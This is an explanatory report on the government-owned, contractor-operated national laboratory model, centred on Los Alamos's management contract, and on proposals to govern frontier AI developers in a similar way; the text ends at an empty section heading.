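# Government-Owned, Contractor-Operated National Laboratories as a Model for Governing Frontier AI

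## What a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory is

The United States government owns Los Alamos National Laboratory, the New Mexico site where physicists designed the first atomic bombs, but very few of the people who work there are federal employees. A private organisation hires them and runs the laboratory under contract. Some writers have proposed the same arrangement for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The government would take charge of frontier AI, but private organisations would still run the laboratories.

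In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, the government owns the site, buildings and equipment, and a private organisation employs the staff and runs the work. *Historical perspective*, an unsigned account of the model, traces this split to Los Alamos, where the University of California supplied the employees and managers.

A government that wants research done has at least two other ways to get it. It can hire the researchers itself, as the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns Los Alamos and most of the other national laboratories, does at the National Energy Technology Laboratory. That laboratory mainly studies fossil fuels, and federal managers run it with help from contractors. Or the government can leave the work to a company with its own premises and staff, such as OpenAI, and take the finished product. The DOE's *Agency Financial Report* (2025) records that OpenAI's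 reasoning models were installed on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, during the 2025 fiscal year. That made OpenAI a supplier to Los Alamos, without giving it any part in running the laboratory or giving the government any ownership of the company.

If the government falls out with the operator of a GOCO laboratory, it can end the contract, bring in another operator and keep the laboratory, as it has done at Los Alamos (see the history below). If it fell out with OpenAI, the company would keep its offices, staff and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). A federally staffed laboratory has no operator to dismiss, so the government could only move or replace officials.

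### The contract and the research center

People often use two other common terms as synonyms for GOCO. Both overlap heavily with it, but each means something different.

DOE uses a management and operating (M&O) contract, a long-term agreement under which a private organisation runs a whole laboratory or plant and the government reimburses its costs. DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* outlines a division of labour in which the government sets the research objectives and keeps the controls it needs over security, safety and public money, while the contractor handles daily operations. The work must be ongoing and closely related to DOE's own mission, so DOE would not use an M&O contract to buy a single building or a batch of computers.

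The main operator may not run every part of a laboratory. At Los Alamos, a separate company, Newport News Nuclear BWXT Los Alamos, holds the contract to clean up old waste. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists it beside the main operator as of July 2026.

Federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a status held by a privately run research body that has a long-term relationship with one federal sponsor. The sponsor relies on the center for work that neither the sponsor's own staff nor ordinary contractors could do as well, and it has to keep checking that this is still true. According to the DOE Office of Science, DOE reviews each of its centers at least every five years to assess whether it still needs the center, whether another source could meet the need, and whether the center has remained objective and independent.

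Within DOE, the two categories overlap but are not identical. Of the 24 M&O contracts on the July 2026 list, 16 cover FFRDCs, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that design nuclear weapons and their components. The other eight cover sites that are not FFRDCs, because they do more production, storage or testing than research. These include the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles and dismantles warheads, and the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. All 24 are some form of cost-plus contract, in which the government pays the cost of the work plus a fee.

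Outside DOE, an FFRDC may lack an M&O contract or may not be a GOCO laboratory. NASA owns the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and the California Institute of Technology runs it, so it is both a GOCO laboratory and an FFRDC, but it has no M&O contract. RAND, a policy research organisation, runs an FFRDC for the Air Force from its own offices, so that center is not a GOCO laboratory. A proposal to make an AI developer "an FFRDC" therefore leaves open who would own the computers, whereas an M&O contract on the DOE pattern would mean that the government owns them.

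The contractors include universities, companies and non-profits. Stanford, Princeton and Iowa State each run a laboratory directly. Honeywell, a manufacturer, owns the company that runs Sandia. Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Ohio, operates seven of the sixteen FFRDCs on the list, alone or with partners. The contractor is often a limited liability company that several better-known organisations set up to hold one contract.

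### From the Manhattan Project to the present agencies

The model began as a way of hiring people. In 1942 the Army's Corps of Engineers took over the atomic bomb project, through its Manhattan Engineer District, and needed scientists who had no wish to join the Army. NNSA's *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts* gives recruiting and retaining scientific and technical talent as the reason for the contracts, and the DOE Office of Science gives much the same reason. The wartime history supports this account, although both bodies still depend on the model and have some interest in a flattering story about its origin. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, first intended to commission the Los Alamos scientists as officers. But Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's first director, badly wanted to hire physicists who refused to work in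 uniform, and Groves gave way.

The University of California agreed to run Los Alamos instead. When the laboratory opened in 1943, the university was the employer, and the Army kept the land and buildings. For physicists coming from universities, this was a familiar kind of job, though the site was fenced.

Congress made the wartime arrangement permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, to take over from the Army, and allowed it to hire private organisations to operate government-owned plants. The purpose, in words that the DOE Office of Science quotes, was to gain "the full advantage of the skill and experience of American industry". Although this language refers to plants and industry, the best-known contractor was a university. Industrial companies soon became contractors too. AT&T was the original manager of Sandia, and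 Lockheed Martin took over in 1993.

The 1946 provision allowed the Commission to use contractors but did not require it to, so a federally staffed system would also have been lawful. Officials repeatedly chose contractors, and their successors have continued to do so.

The University of California kept running Los Alamos while the government reorganised the agencies that oversaw it. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s, and in 1977 it created DOE, which took over the laboratories. In 2000, after a series of security scandals, Congress set up the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE, to take charge of the weapons laboratories and plants.

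### Who has run Los Alamos

The university held the contract alone for more than sixty years. The government opened the contract to competition in 2005, according to *UC retains management of Los Alamos nuclear laboratory with new contract* (Sekar, 2018). The university kept its place at the laboratory by joining the winning team, both then and thirteen years later.

| Operator | Members | Form | Period |
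|---|---|---|---|
| University of California | The university alone | Public university | 1943 to 2006 |
| Los Alamos National Security LLC | University of California, Bechtel National, BWX Technologies, AECOM | For-profit consortium | 2006 to October 2018 |
| Triad National Security LLC | Battelle Memorial Institute, Texas A&M University System, University of California | Non-profit consortium | Since 1 November 2018 |

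Los Alamos National Security brought in Bechtel, a construction and engineering company, as the senior industrial partner. Its 2006 contract included options that could have extended it to 2026, according to Exchange Monitor, a trade publication on the nuclear weapons complex. NNSA cut the contract short after a series of safety and management failures.

The competition that followed shows how a change of operator works. Physics Today's *UC hangs on to the Los Alamos contract* (2018) reported that Bechtel, effectively half of the outgoing partnership, bid with Purdue University against its old partner. Two more teams were believed to be competing. DOE announced on 8 June 2018 that Triad had won a contract worth $2.5 billion a year for five years, with up to five one-year extensions. The old operator stayed on through a four-month handover, and in November Triad took over a working laboratory.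 The government had owned the plutonium, buildings and computers all along, so the parties had nothing to buy or sell.

How much changed is debatable. One of the three members of the new operator had been at the laboratory since 1943. Jay Coghlan of Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that monitors the weapons sites, suggested to Sekar that the university had bid with new partners to repair its reputation after the safety lapses. To replace an operator, a government has to find another able to do the job, and few organisations have experience of running a nuclear weapons laboratory.

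In December 2022, NNSA announced that it had exercised all five extension years of Triad's contract at once, citing mainly its need for continuity (NNSA, 2022). The contract now ends in October 2028, and the Department of Energy's July 2026 list shows no further options.

NNSA has not publicly announced whether it will then extend the contract again or open it to competition. Its planning document also gives October 2028 for Los Alamos and treats the next step as open. The list alone would be weak evidence because it is not always up to date. It shows the Livermore contract ending in September 2026, but NNSA says it has formally extended that contract to 2031. An undated and admittedly notional schedule in the planning document lists Los Alamos for 2038, which implies an extension of about ten years. Such an extension would require a review of Triad's performance, a comparison of extension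 with competition, and the approval of the Secretary of Energy.

The extension at Los Alamos looks more likely after a decision about Sandia, which had been in the same schedule under the same conditions. In November 2026, NNSA gave Honeywell's subsidiary up to ten more years at Sandia without inviting other offers, as Defense Daily reported in *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years*. The additional period could be worth about $63.55 billion.

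DOE's stated policy is to prefer full and open competition but allow extensions that officials can justify case by case. Extensions have been common. When the DOE Office of Science drew up its table of contracts, Stanford had run the SLAC accelerator laboratory since 1962 and Battelle had run Pacific Northwest National Laboratory since 1965, and neither had ever faced a new competition. Six of NNSA's eight M&O contracts were due to expire in 2026 and 2027. NNSA chose to space out the competitions, partly because it judged that holding them all at once would require more good senior managers than bidders could find and more time than its own staff had. It now aims for one competition every other year, and the Pantex contract it awarded in 2024 can last for twenty years.

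### The size of the system

DOE oversees 17 national laboratories. Contractors run 16 of them under management and operating (M&O) contracts, and the exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory. DOE also has eight other M&O sites and about a dozen separate contracts for cleanup and site services.

Spending on the laboratories is harder to determine than the number of sites. DOE's net costs for the 2025 fiscal year were $66 billion, but that accounting figure includes items such as revised estimates of contractor pensions, and it covers much besides the laboratories. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) reports that upwards of 90 percent of the annual budget goes to contracts, including those for construction and environmental cleanup as well as for running laboratories. A later audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General's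 *National Nuclear Security Administration’s Management and Operating Contractors Generally Classified Subcontracts* (2026), states that the department carries out 90 percent of its mission through M&O contracts in particular. It is unclear how to measure a percentage of a mission, so the figure is best read as "nearly all of it".

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2024 that about 1,800 federal staff at NNSA oversaw more than 55,000 M&O contractor employees. That is roughly thirty contractor employees for each federal one, and NNSA's contractor employees alone outnumbered DOE's entire federal workforce by more than three to one. During 2025, DOE lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees through resignation programmes, retirements and other personnel actions, and a government-wide hiring freeze was in force for most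 of the year. The Inspector General does not break the loss down by agency, so the present ratio at NNSA is uncertain.

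## Proposals to run frontier AI as a national laboratory

People with very different aims have called on the United States to run AI development like a national laboratory or a new Manhattan Project. Their proposals differ most over who would own the computers and model weights and who would employ the researchers. Few of the best-known proposals clearly combine government ownership with a contractor's staff, as a GOCO arrangement does, even when they cite the national laboratories as a model.

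### Turning AI companies into public agencies

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) makes the most direct appeal to the national laboratories. Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over the two companies if investors lose faith in them. They argue that a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, while Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind.

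Schneier and Sanders would split each AI company in two. A publicly managed body "akin to national labs" would do the research and develop the products under congressional supervision. The data centres would become something like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated charges. Schneier and Sanders also want the new bodies to make their models open, train only on properly licensed data and stop pursuing human-level AI.

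Schneier and Sanders propose government agencies rather than GOCO laboratories, with pay in line with the civil service, and they would let dissatisfied researchers leave. Their model resembles DOE's federally staffed National Energy Technology Laboratory much more than Los Alamos. They point to American successes in spaceflight and nuclear power, but the scientists at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and wartime Los Alamos worked for universities, so those successes are poor evidence that an agency on civil-service pay could keep AI researchers.

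The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs should not control AI, which he likens to a weapon of mass destruction. Nationalisation alone would determine who owns the companies but not who employs their staff, so it could lead to either a GOCO laboratory or a federal agency.

### A contractor-run center for testing AI

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, makes a smaller proposal in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. The Department of Commerce would sponsor a new FFRDC, and an outside organisation would manage it. The center would develop ways to measure what AI models can do, look for security risks in American and foreign models, and advise on technical standards and export controls.

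FAS chose this form largely because of pay and hiring. People who join AI companies straight from a PhD often receive twice the pay cap that applies to nearly all government workers, and senior researchers receive at least five times as much as the cap. Some also hold shares in AI companies, which complicates federal employment. An FFRDC could hire outside the federal rules. FAS does not expect pay alone to attract people. It hopes some will also come for the freedom to publish and to choose important problems, which already draws industry researchers to universities. The Army had a similar reason for turning to a university at Los Alamos. If FAS is right about the pay gap, the agencies that Schneier and Sanders want would lose many of the staff they had just inherited.

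The proposal follows the GOCO model in using contractor staff, but it does not necessarily require government ownership of the computers. The center's budget could pay for either its own chips or cloud services, so it might work largely on rented computers.

The center would experiment on models that others have already trained rather than develop frontier AI itself. This would avoid most of the expense of building an industry-scale model, which FAS notes can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A first version would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. FAS compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, an existing FFRDC with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

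Even a center of this size would take time to set up. Recent FFRDCs took about 18 months from announcement, which FAS acknowledges is long for AI. Commerce would first have to show that no existing body could do the work and that its own officials had the expertise to judge the results. A government that took charge of a frontier developer would need more of this expertise.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

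Two widely cited statements from 2024 concern a much larger government effort. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, called for a Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite both in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, a study of how likely such a project is.

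The Manhattan Project included the first GOCO laboratory, but a comparison to it does not have to imply a GOCO arrangement. A government could copy the project's urgency, spending and secrecy by paying AI companies to work in their own data centres. Aschenbrenner's phrase could cover that arrangement, a GOCO laboratory or a federal agency, so his forecast is better read as a claim about government control than as a plan for a particular institution.

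### Shares, charters and bans

Politicians have mostly explored ways of influencing AI companies without running them. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The government would then own part of a company, but the company would still own its computers and employ its staff.

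Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, released a framework in October 2026 that would require AI companies to obtain federal charters, as national banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a ten-year charter that would reserve seats on company boards for labour and public-interest representatives and require federal approval before companies release high-risk systems. Jayapal had not introduced the framework as a bill by late November.

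The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Democrats and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026, is harsher. According to Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a column that strongly opposes the bill, it would pause the training of large models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules, and companies that broke the law could forfeit their intellectual property and other assets. Forfeiture could give the government an AI company's property, but the sponsors want to stop dangerous work, whereas a GOCO contract would continue it under public ownership.

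| Proposal | Who would own the computers and models | Who would employ the staff | GOCO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Sanders | Public bodies, with local or regional owners for the data centres | The government | No |
| FAS | Depends on whether the center buys or rents | A contractor | Possibly, but not for building frontier AI |
| Trump's equity stakes | The companies, with the government as a shareholder | The companies | No |
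| Jayapal's charters | The companies | The companies | No |

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier AI but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. One candidate is the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate private developers that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking. Citing Politico, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits where AI systems help to build their successors.

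A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, which treats the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning.

### How likely a government project is

Anderson-Samways and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tried to quantify this in 2025. They invited 26 people to a three-hour online workshop, and 11 came, six of them professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The participants gave their estimates privately, saw one another's reasons, looked at historical data, discussed the question and revised their estimates.

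Participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to make research on AI algorithms go ten times faster, assuming that someone in the United States would build that system by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led if the government decided when training started and stopped and also acquired the finished model.

The average estimate was 34%. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also asked how the government might do it:

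| Form of project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| The government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% |
| One private company works under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| One government laboratory does all the work | 4% |
| A project moves from a company to a government laboratory partway through | 4% |
| The government legally compels one company to do the work | 3% |

None of these rows corresponds exactly to GOCO. The survey counted any laboratory with majority government ownership as a government laboratory, and gave the contractor-operated Lawrence Livermore as an example. A GOCO laboratory could therefore fall under the third or fourth row, which total 8%, or be part of a group of laboratories in the first row, which received 14%. So the participants' estimate for a project involving a GOCO laboratory is at most 22%, and probably much lower, because the 14% also covers groups made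 up entirely of private companies.

Four participants doubted that a government laboratory could do the work alone because such laboratories were far behind industry in computing power and especially in talent. Supporters of a joint project thought the government would rather draw on several companies than choose only one. Two of these supporters also pointed out that the category was so broad that it was bound to receive a higher estimate.

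The historical data suggested a higher chance of a government-led project than the participants gave. Among 35 American innovations, the government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the past advances in AI. Weighting every group of cases equally gives a 59% chance. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, though usually not by much. The figure from the data depends heavily on whether one treats frontier AI as a megaproject or as a continuation of past AI research.

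The survey had only eleven participants, too few to settle the question, and they disagreed. The forecasters' average estimate was 28% and the policy experts' was 40%, while the average participant's uncertainty range was 11% to 61%. Participants also noted that the government might wait until a company had built a powerful system and then acquire it, which the survey would not count.

*Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, was looser and had an earlier deadline. The 82 forecasters gave a 20% chance that the government would take control of any US AI company or project before 2029. The two figures measure different things, but both groups considered government control a serious possibility, though less likely than not.

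### What the laboratories do with AI now

The national laboratories currently use AI mainly for science. FAS cites substantial programmes at Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley. President Trump's Genesis Mission, launched by executive order in November 2025, extends this approach by having DOE combine the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data for AI-assisted research.

For general-purpose models, the laboratories can turn to companies, as Los Alamos did with OpenAI. This gives laboratory staff experience in running frontier models on government machines under government security, but much less practice in training them, which is the skill an operator of a national AI laboratory would need most. So a GOCO laboratory for frontier AI would probably have to bring in an existing AI company, or most of its staff, as the contractor.

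### The case for piecemeal control

Many opponents of a national AI laboratory accept that the government will want some control over frontier AI but doubt that it needs to own the developers. In a 2024 analysis, Cheng and Katzke expected the government to add controls one at a time and to take companies over only as a last resort.

The Cairo Review describes how the government could take control in stages. The government would first require companies to report on their training runs and submit their models for testing. It might then insist on approving certain releases. Later it could bring companies into classified work and decide who gets scarce chips and electricity. Outright nationalisation would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. A takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability and intellectual property, and the new owner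 would have to sort out the companies' commitments to cloud providers, chip suppliers and business customers.

Events in 2026 support part of this account. In June, the president issued an order setting up a voluntary 30-day process for companies to give the government access to new models before release. The government was also able to temporarily restrict access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model without owning the company, after reports that users could get around the model's safeguards.

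The Fable 5 dispute also shows why ownership might appeal to a government. The Cairo Review found no settled answer on who had the authority to delay or restrict the model, and it describes officials, Anthropic and cloud providers improvising a decision. If the government owned the model, its right to withhold the model would be much clearer. Whether that clarity justifies a takeover depends on whether Congress could provide it at lower cost with a law on model releases.

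### The case for private investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects to national ownership itself. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more private companies develop AGI under government regulation, with shares available to people and governments worldwide. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies. Foreign powers could then gain from an American success, and might feel less pressure to race against the United States.

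Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a US government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who live elsewhere. He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from zero, when everyone has the same amount, to one, when one person has everything. He estimates the coefficient at about 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership and about 0.96 for a US government project, even if every American had an equal stake in it.

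The gap is small, and the comparison makes Bostrom's plan look better than it should because it equates share ownership with influence. His own example includes special shares with 1,000 votes each, some of which could go to founders, so control could be much more concentrated than ownership. His plan also relies on a government keeping its promise not to seize a company that might become central to national security. Bostrom recognises this danger and suggests spreading data centres across several countries to make seizure harder.

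His warning about democratic control is stronger. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president. So a public laboratory can operate without public oversight. But that was a secret wartime project, and Congress has much more access to today's laboratories.

Others object to government control on general free-market grounds. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership, and that the United States should reject them for AI.

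### Would the researchers stay?

The objection most specific to AI concerns staff. jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier AI company, raises it in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, written after the Department of War threatened in February 2026 to use emergency production powers against Anthropic. The department wanted to change the terms on which it could use Claude.

jhallard argues that no one has a reliable recipe for a frontier model. Success depends on a few researchers who know which experiments to trust and how to work together, and they have written down little of what they know. Many are already rich, and California's rules let them move freely between companies. As evidence that such a team is hard to assemble, jhallard cites Meta, which hired leading researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still did not return to the front rank.

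The essay then imagines the government forcing Anthropic to remove a model's refusals to do certain military work. Staff stay late less often, and the work takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important researchers leave, probably starting with those who work on safety. Investors grow nervous, and the government guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats. Customers switch to better products, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

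This scenario is invented, and each step could go differently. It also describes a government acting against a company's will. A GOCO contract with a willing operator would avoid some of the damage, because researchers could keep their employer and might keep pay well above the civil-service level. Higher pay would do less to retain people who object to the work itself, and according to jhallard, those are often the people a laboratory most needs to keep.

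A change of ownership would also threaten the company's commercial business. Los Alamos works mainly for the government and has never depended on millions of daily users, but an AI company gets revenue from its customers, as well as data that help improve its next model. A national AI laboratory would lose both unless its contract allowed it to keep selling to the public.

The government could make leaving less attractive. One workshop participant suggested that the government might ban AGI research at private companies and hire the researchers who lost their jobs. They would have nowhere else in the country to do the same work, although some might move abroad or change fields. The fear of losing staff is therefore strongest when the government takes over one company and leaves its competitors free to hire.

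## How the management and operating contract divides the work

Broadly, the government sets the work of a GOCO laboratory and the operator carries it out. At Los Alamos, NNSA can also change many of the current operator Triad's obligations without its consent, so Triad is less independent than this division of work suggests.

The terms appear in NNSA's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2017), the form Triad signed as a bidder, and its attached clauses. They also appear in NNSA's running copy of the contract, which includes changes up to January 2026. NNSA sometimes renumbers clauses, so the clause numbers beginning with G and H, which come from a 2021 version, may have changed.

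### The regulations behind the contract

Subpart 17.6 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchasing, covers M&O contracts. An agency needs authority from Congress to use one, and the head of the agency must approve it in writing. The work must take place in facilities that the government owns or controls and be largely separate from the contractor's other business. The subpart also bars the contractor from determining basic government policy, supervising government employees or exercising the government's regulatory powers.

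Los Alamos is also an FFRDC, so clause H-31 requires Triad to follow FAR section 35.017. Under that section, an FFRDC gets unusual access to government data and facilities. In return, it must act in the public interest, stay objective and independent, avoid conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs to its sponsor. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private companies. H-31 also requires that running Los Alamos be Triad's only purpose.

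Part 970 of DOE's acquisition regulation supplements or replaces the general federal clauses. One of its rules, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *970.5200 Scope of subpart*, describes M&O contracts as "hybrid contracts" because they can combine several ordinary contract types. The Triad contract sets a fixed price for the initial handover, provides for cost reimbursement plus a fee for running the laboratory, and allows separate terms for each large construction project.

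### One job, from appropriation to report

The production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, shows how work passes through the contract. Congress set a legal target of at least 30 pits during 2026, and it votes the money each year. Clause H-20 gave Triad six months from taking over to work out a schedule with NNSA for reaching 30 pits a year by then. Under clause B-5, NNSA has to pay only if Congress appropriates the money, except possibly for its promise to cover nuclear accidents.

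The contracting officer, a federal official with the power to bind the government to a contract, then adds the money in instalments. By 29 January 2026, NNSA had committed $32.1 billion to the Triad contract. It committed about $4.2 billion of that in the year to the end of September 2025, far above the $2.5 billion a year that DOE announced in 2018. The officer can also take money back, and withdrew $196 million in June 2025.

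Triad needs permission to start work even when there is money on the contract. Under DOE's standard clause, *970.5211-1 Work authorization*, officials send the contractor guidance before each fiscal year. The contractor replies with a description of the work it recommends, a budget and a schedule. The two sides then try to agree on the details, but the contracting officer can assign work unilaterally. Triad could therefore argue that a schedule for making pits was unrealistic, but it could not refuse the job just because it disagreed. *970.1170-2 Contract provision* requires this clause in every contract to manage and operate a DOE site.

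A related rule, reprinted by CustomsMobile, requires the authorisation to come before the contractor begins work or incurs any costs. In an emergency, FindLaw's *48.970.5211-1 Work authorization* allows the contractor to take the action it needs to keep operating safely, but the contractor must notify the contracting officer within 24 hours and propose changes to the cost and schedule within 30 days.

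Triad then organises the work, assigns staff and hires subcontractors. Under clause F-1, the contracting officer can at any time order Triad to stop all or part of the work for 90 days, and must then cancel the order or end that work unless the two sides agree on more time. Under clause F-2, any federal or contractor employee may tell Triad to stop an activity that poses an imminent danger to people or the environment.

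Under this cost-reimbursement contract, Triad pays the laboratory's bills with government money, which it draws from a special bank account as it spends. Few universities or non-profits could pay a multibillion-dollar laboratory's bills themselves and wait to be reimbursed. The contracting officer can still reject a cost as unreasonable, unrelated to the contract or contrary to its terms, and Triad then has to cover it with its own money.

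At the end of the year, NNSA assesses Triad's results against a plan. NNSA tries to agree on the plan with Triad but can impose its own version, and it can revise the plan until 60 days before the evaluation period ends. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), dated 12 December, covers Triad's work from October 2024 through September 2025. The rating determines Triad's award fee, the part of its profit that depends on performance.

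Triad can work for other customers, such as federal agencies and companies, but only as the contracting officer directs. NNSA estimated the cost of this work at $355 million for the year that began in November 2024.

### Property and rules

DOE has custody of Los Alamos on the government's behalf, according to NNSA's *FY 2023 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan*. Under DOE's standard property clause, title to equipment that Triad buys at the government's direct expense passes straight from the seller to the government. Triad needs the contracting officer's written permission to buy or lease land or buildings.

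The government also owns most of the records, but Triad owns some, including its purchasing files, staff disciplinary records and board papers. If Triad moves laboratory business onto a parent organisation's computer systems, clause H-29 requires it to ensure that a successor can easily take over the data.

The contract binds the contractor to DOE's internal directives on matters such as safety, security and construction by listing them in an appendix. These directives would not normally bind a private company. DOE's standard clause lets the contracting officer add a directive without the contractor's consent, after giving the contractor a chance to explain how it would affect costs and schedules. DOE can therefore tighten a safety requirement at Los Alamos without a new law or a public rule-making.

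Triad can propose a different way to meet a directive, such as adopting a standard from private industry. NNSA must approve the alternative first and can restore the original requirement if the alternative does not work. The contracting officer can also unilaterally rewrite contract clauses when law, regulation or policy changes, and Triad agreed in advance that these changes would not entitle it to a higher fee.

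Triad has some protection against informal demands. Under clause G-2, only a contracting officer can change the contract's terms or waive a requirement. If another NNSA official asks for something outside the contract, Triad must report the request in writing and wait for a formal change before acting. This process also slows down changes that both sides want.

### Who hires and dismisses the director

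Under Clause H-17, the staff of Los Alamos are employees of Triad, so Triad chooses, pays and disciplines them. But it needs NNSA's agreement for senior managers.

NNSA's *Modification No. P00195* (2025) names thirteen positions as "key personnel", starting with the laboratory director, Thomas Mason, who was also Triad's president. The other twelve are his deputies and associate directors. NNSA and Triad record changes to this list by amending the contract, as they did in *Modification No. P00211* (2025).

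DOE's key-personnel clause requires the contractor to give notice, justify the change and get the contracting officer's written approval before it replaces a key manager. The contractor can remove a manager immediately for incompetence or misconduct, as long as it informs the contracting officer. Sandia's contract has the same clause. When Sandia created a new deputy director's post in December 2025, the person who took it had to do both the new job and their existing one until a successor for the old job was approved, according to NNSA's *Modification 0281* (2025).

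Clause B-3 penalizes Triad if it moves or removes a key manager without approval during the first three years of the contract, or during the first three years of a replacement's time in the job. Triad forfeits three years of the position's reimbursable salary and bonuses, along with relocation and related costs. The salary and bonuses alone could come to almost $1.5 million at the original limit on reimbursable pay. Disciplinary removals are exempt, so Triad can remove a dishonest manager without paying the penalty.

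Triad can therefore dismiss the director, usually with NNSA's approval. NNSA cannot dismiss him directly because he does not work for it, but it can withhold approval of a successor, give Triad a poor rating, complain to Triad's parent organisations or end the contract.

NNSA also has a say in who owns the operator. Triad needs the contracting officer's permission to replace Battelle, the University of California or Texas A&M as a member, and all three guarantee Triad's performance. A company therefore could not win the contract because of an experienced partner and then drop that partner without NNSA's approval.

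### What the government will reimburse

NNSA controls pay mainly by limiting what it will reimburse. When Triad won the contract, the limit for each key manager was $487,000 a year. The limit rises with an index of employment costs and has since passed $600,000. Triad could pay more, but it would have to cover the difference with its own money.

For other staff, Triad sets salary ranges by comparison with the market and needs approval to pay anyone above the range. NNSA sets separate limits on extra payments:

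| Payment to staff below key-personnel level | Limit on reimbursement |
|---|---|
| Performance bonuses | 3.0% of the previous year's total base salaries |
| Retention pay for scarce or critical skills | 2.5% of the previous year's total base salaries |
| Signing bonus | 20% of base pay or $25,000, whichever is lower |
| Severance | Usually one week's pay for each year of service, up to 26 weeks |

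NNSA raised the limit on performance bonuses from 2.0% to 3.0% in early 2025. Some of the retention money goes to specialists who prevent accidental nuclear chain reactions and to staff on construction projects.

NNSA also limits competition for staff between its own contractors. Staff who move to Los Alamos from one of five other laboratories that Battelle runs or helps to run can carry over their years of service for purposes such as holiday and severance, but Triad may not offer them a signing bonus. With such a bonus, the government would be paying extra to move an employee between its own laboratories.

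### When the contract ends or changes hands

NNSA paid Triad a fixed $12.4 million for the handover in 2018. The contract had a five-year base period and five option years, which NNSA could add without Triad's agreement. NNSA later added all five at once. Defense Daily counted this as the third such extension at a weapons site that year and connected it to NNSA's plan for five-year contracts with five years of options.

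The government can end the contract before it expires. The termination clause is a modified version of the FAR's standard clause for cost-reimbursement contracts, which lets the government end the work if the contractor defaults or if ending it is in the government's interest. A contractor that fails to correct defective work promptly, for example, risks termination for default. The government would still have to settle the contractor's allowable costs, but it would not have to prove wrongdoing to change operators.

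Subpart 17.6 treats an orderly transfer of staff as one reason to use an M&O contract. Clause H-1 covers the rest of the laboratory's business. Triad took over its predecessor's subcontracts, leases, permits, research agreements and lawsuits, and it must pass its own to a successor if the contracting officer tells it to.

Pensions also continue when the operator changes. NNSA's *Management and Operating Contract for the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), the contract with the previous operator, included a clause on transferring the workforce and its pensions. University employees who transferred in 2006 could choose a pension plan much like the one they were leaving. Triad, the current operator, still runs that plan and can charge the government the reasonable cost of funding it.

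The people in charge of weapons work largely stayed when Triad took over in 2018. Michael Bernardin, who had led weapons physics for the old operator, became Triad's head of weapons design (Leone 2018, *Triad Identifies 11 More Future Los Alamos Execs*). Robert Webster, Triad's deputy director for weapons, was a 29-year veteran of the programme who had first come to the laboratory as a graduate student (Los Alamos Daily Post, *Meet Triad's Senior Leadership Team*). Mason, the new director, came from Battelle. These few senior appointments don't show how many people left further down, but they suggest that NNSA replaced the top management without losing the people who knew the weapons.

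### Decisions only federal employees may make

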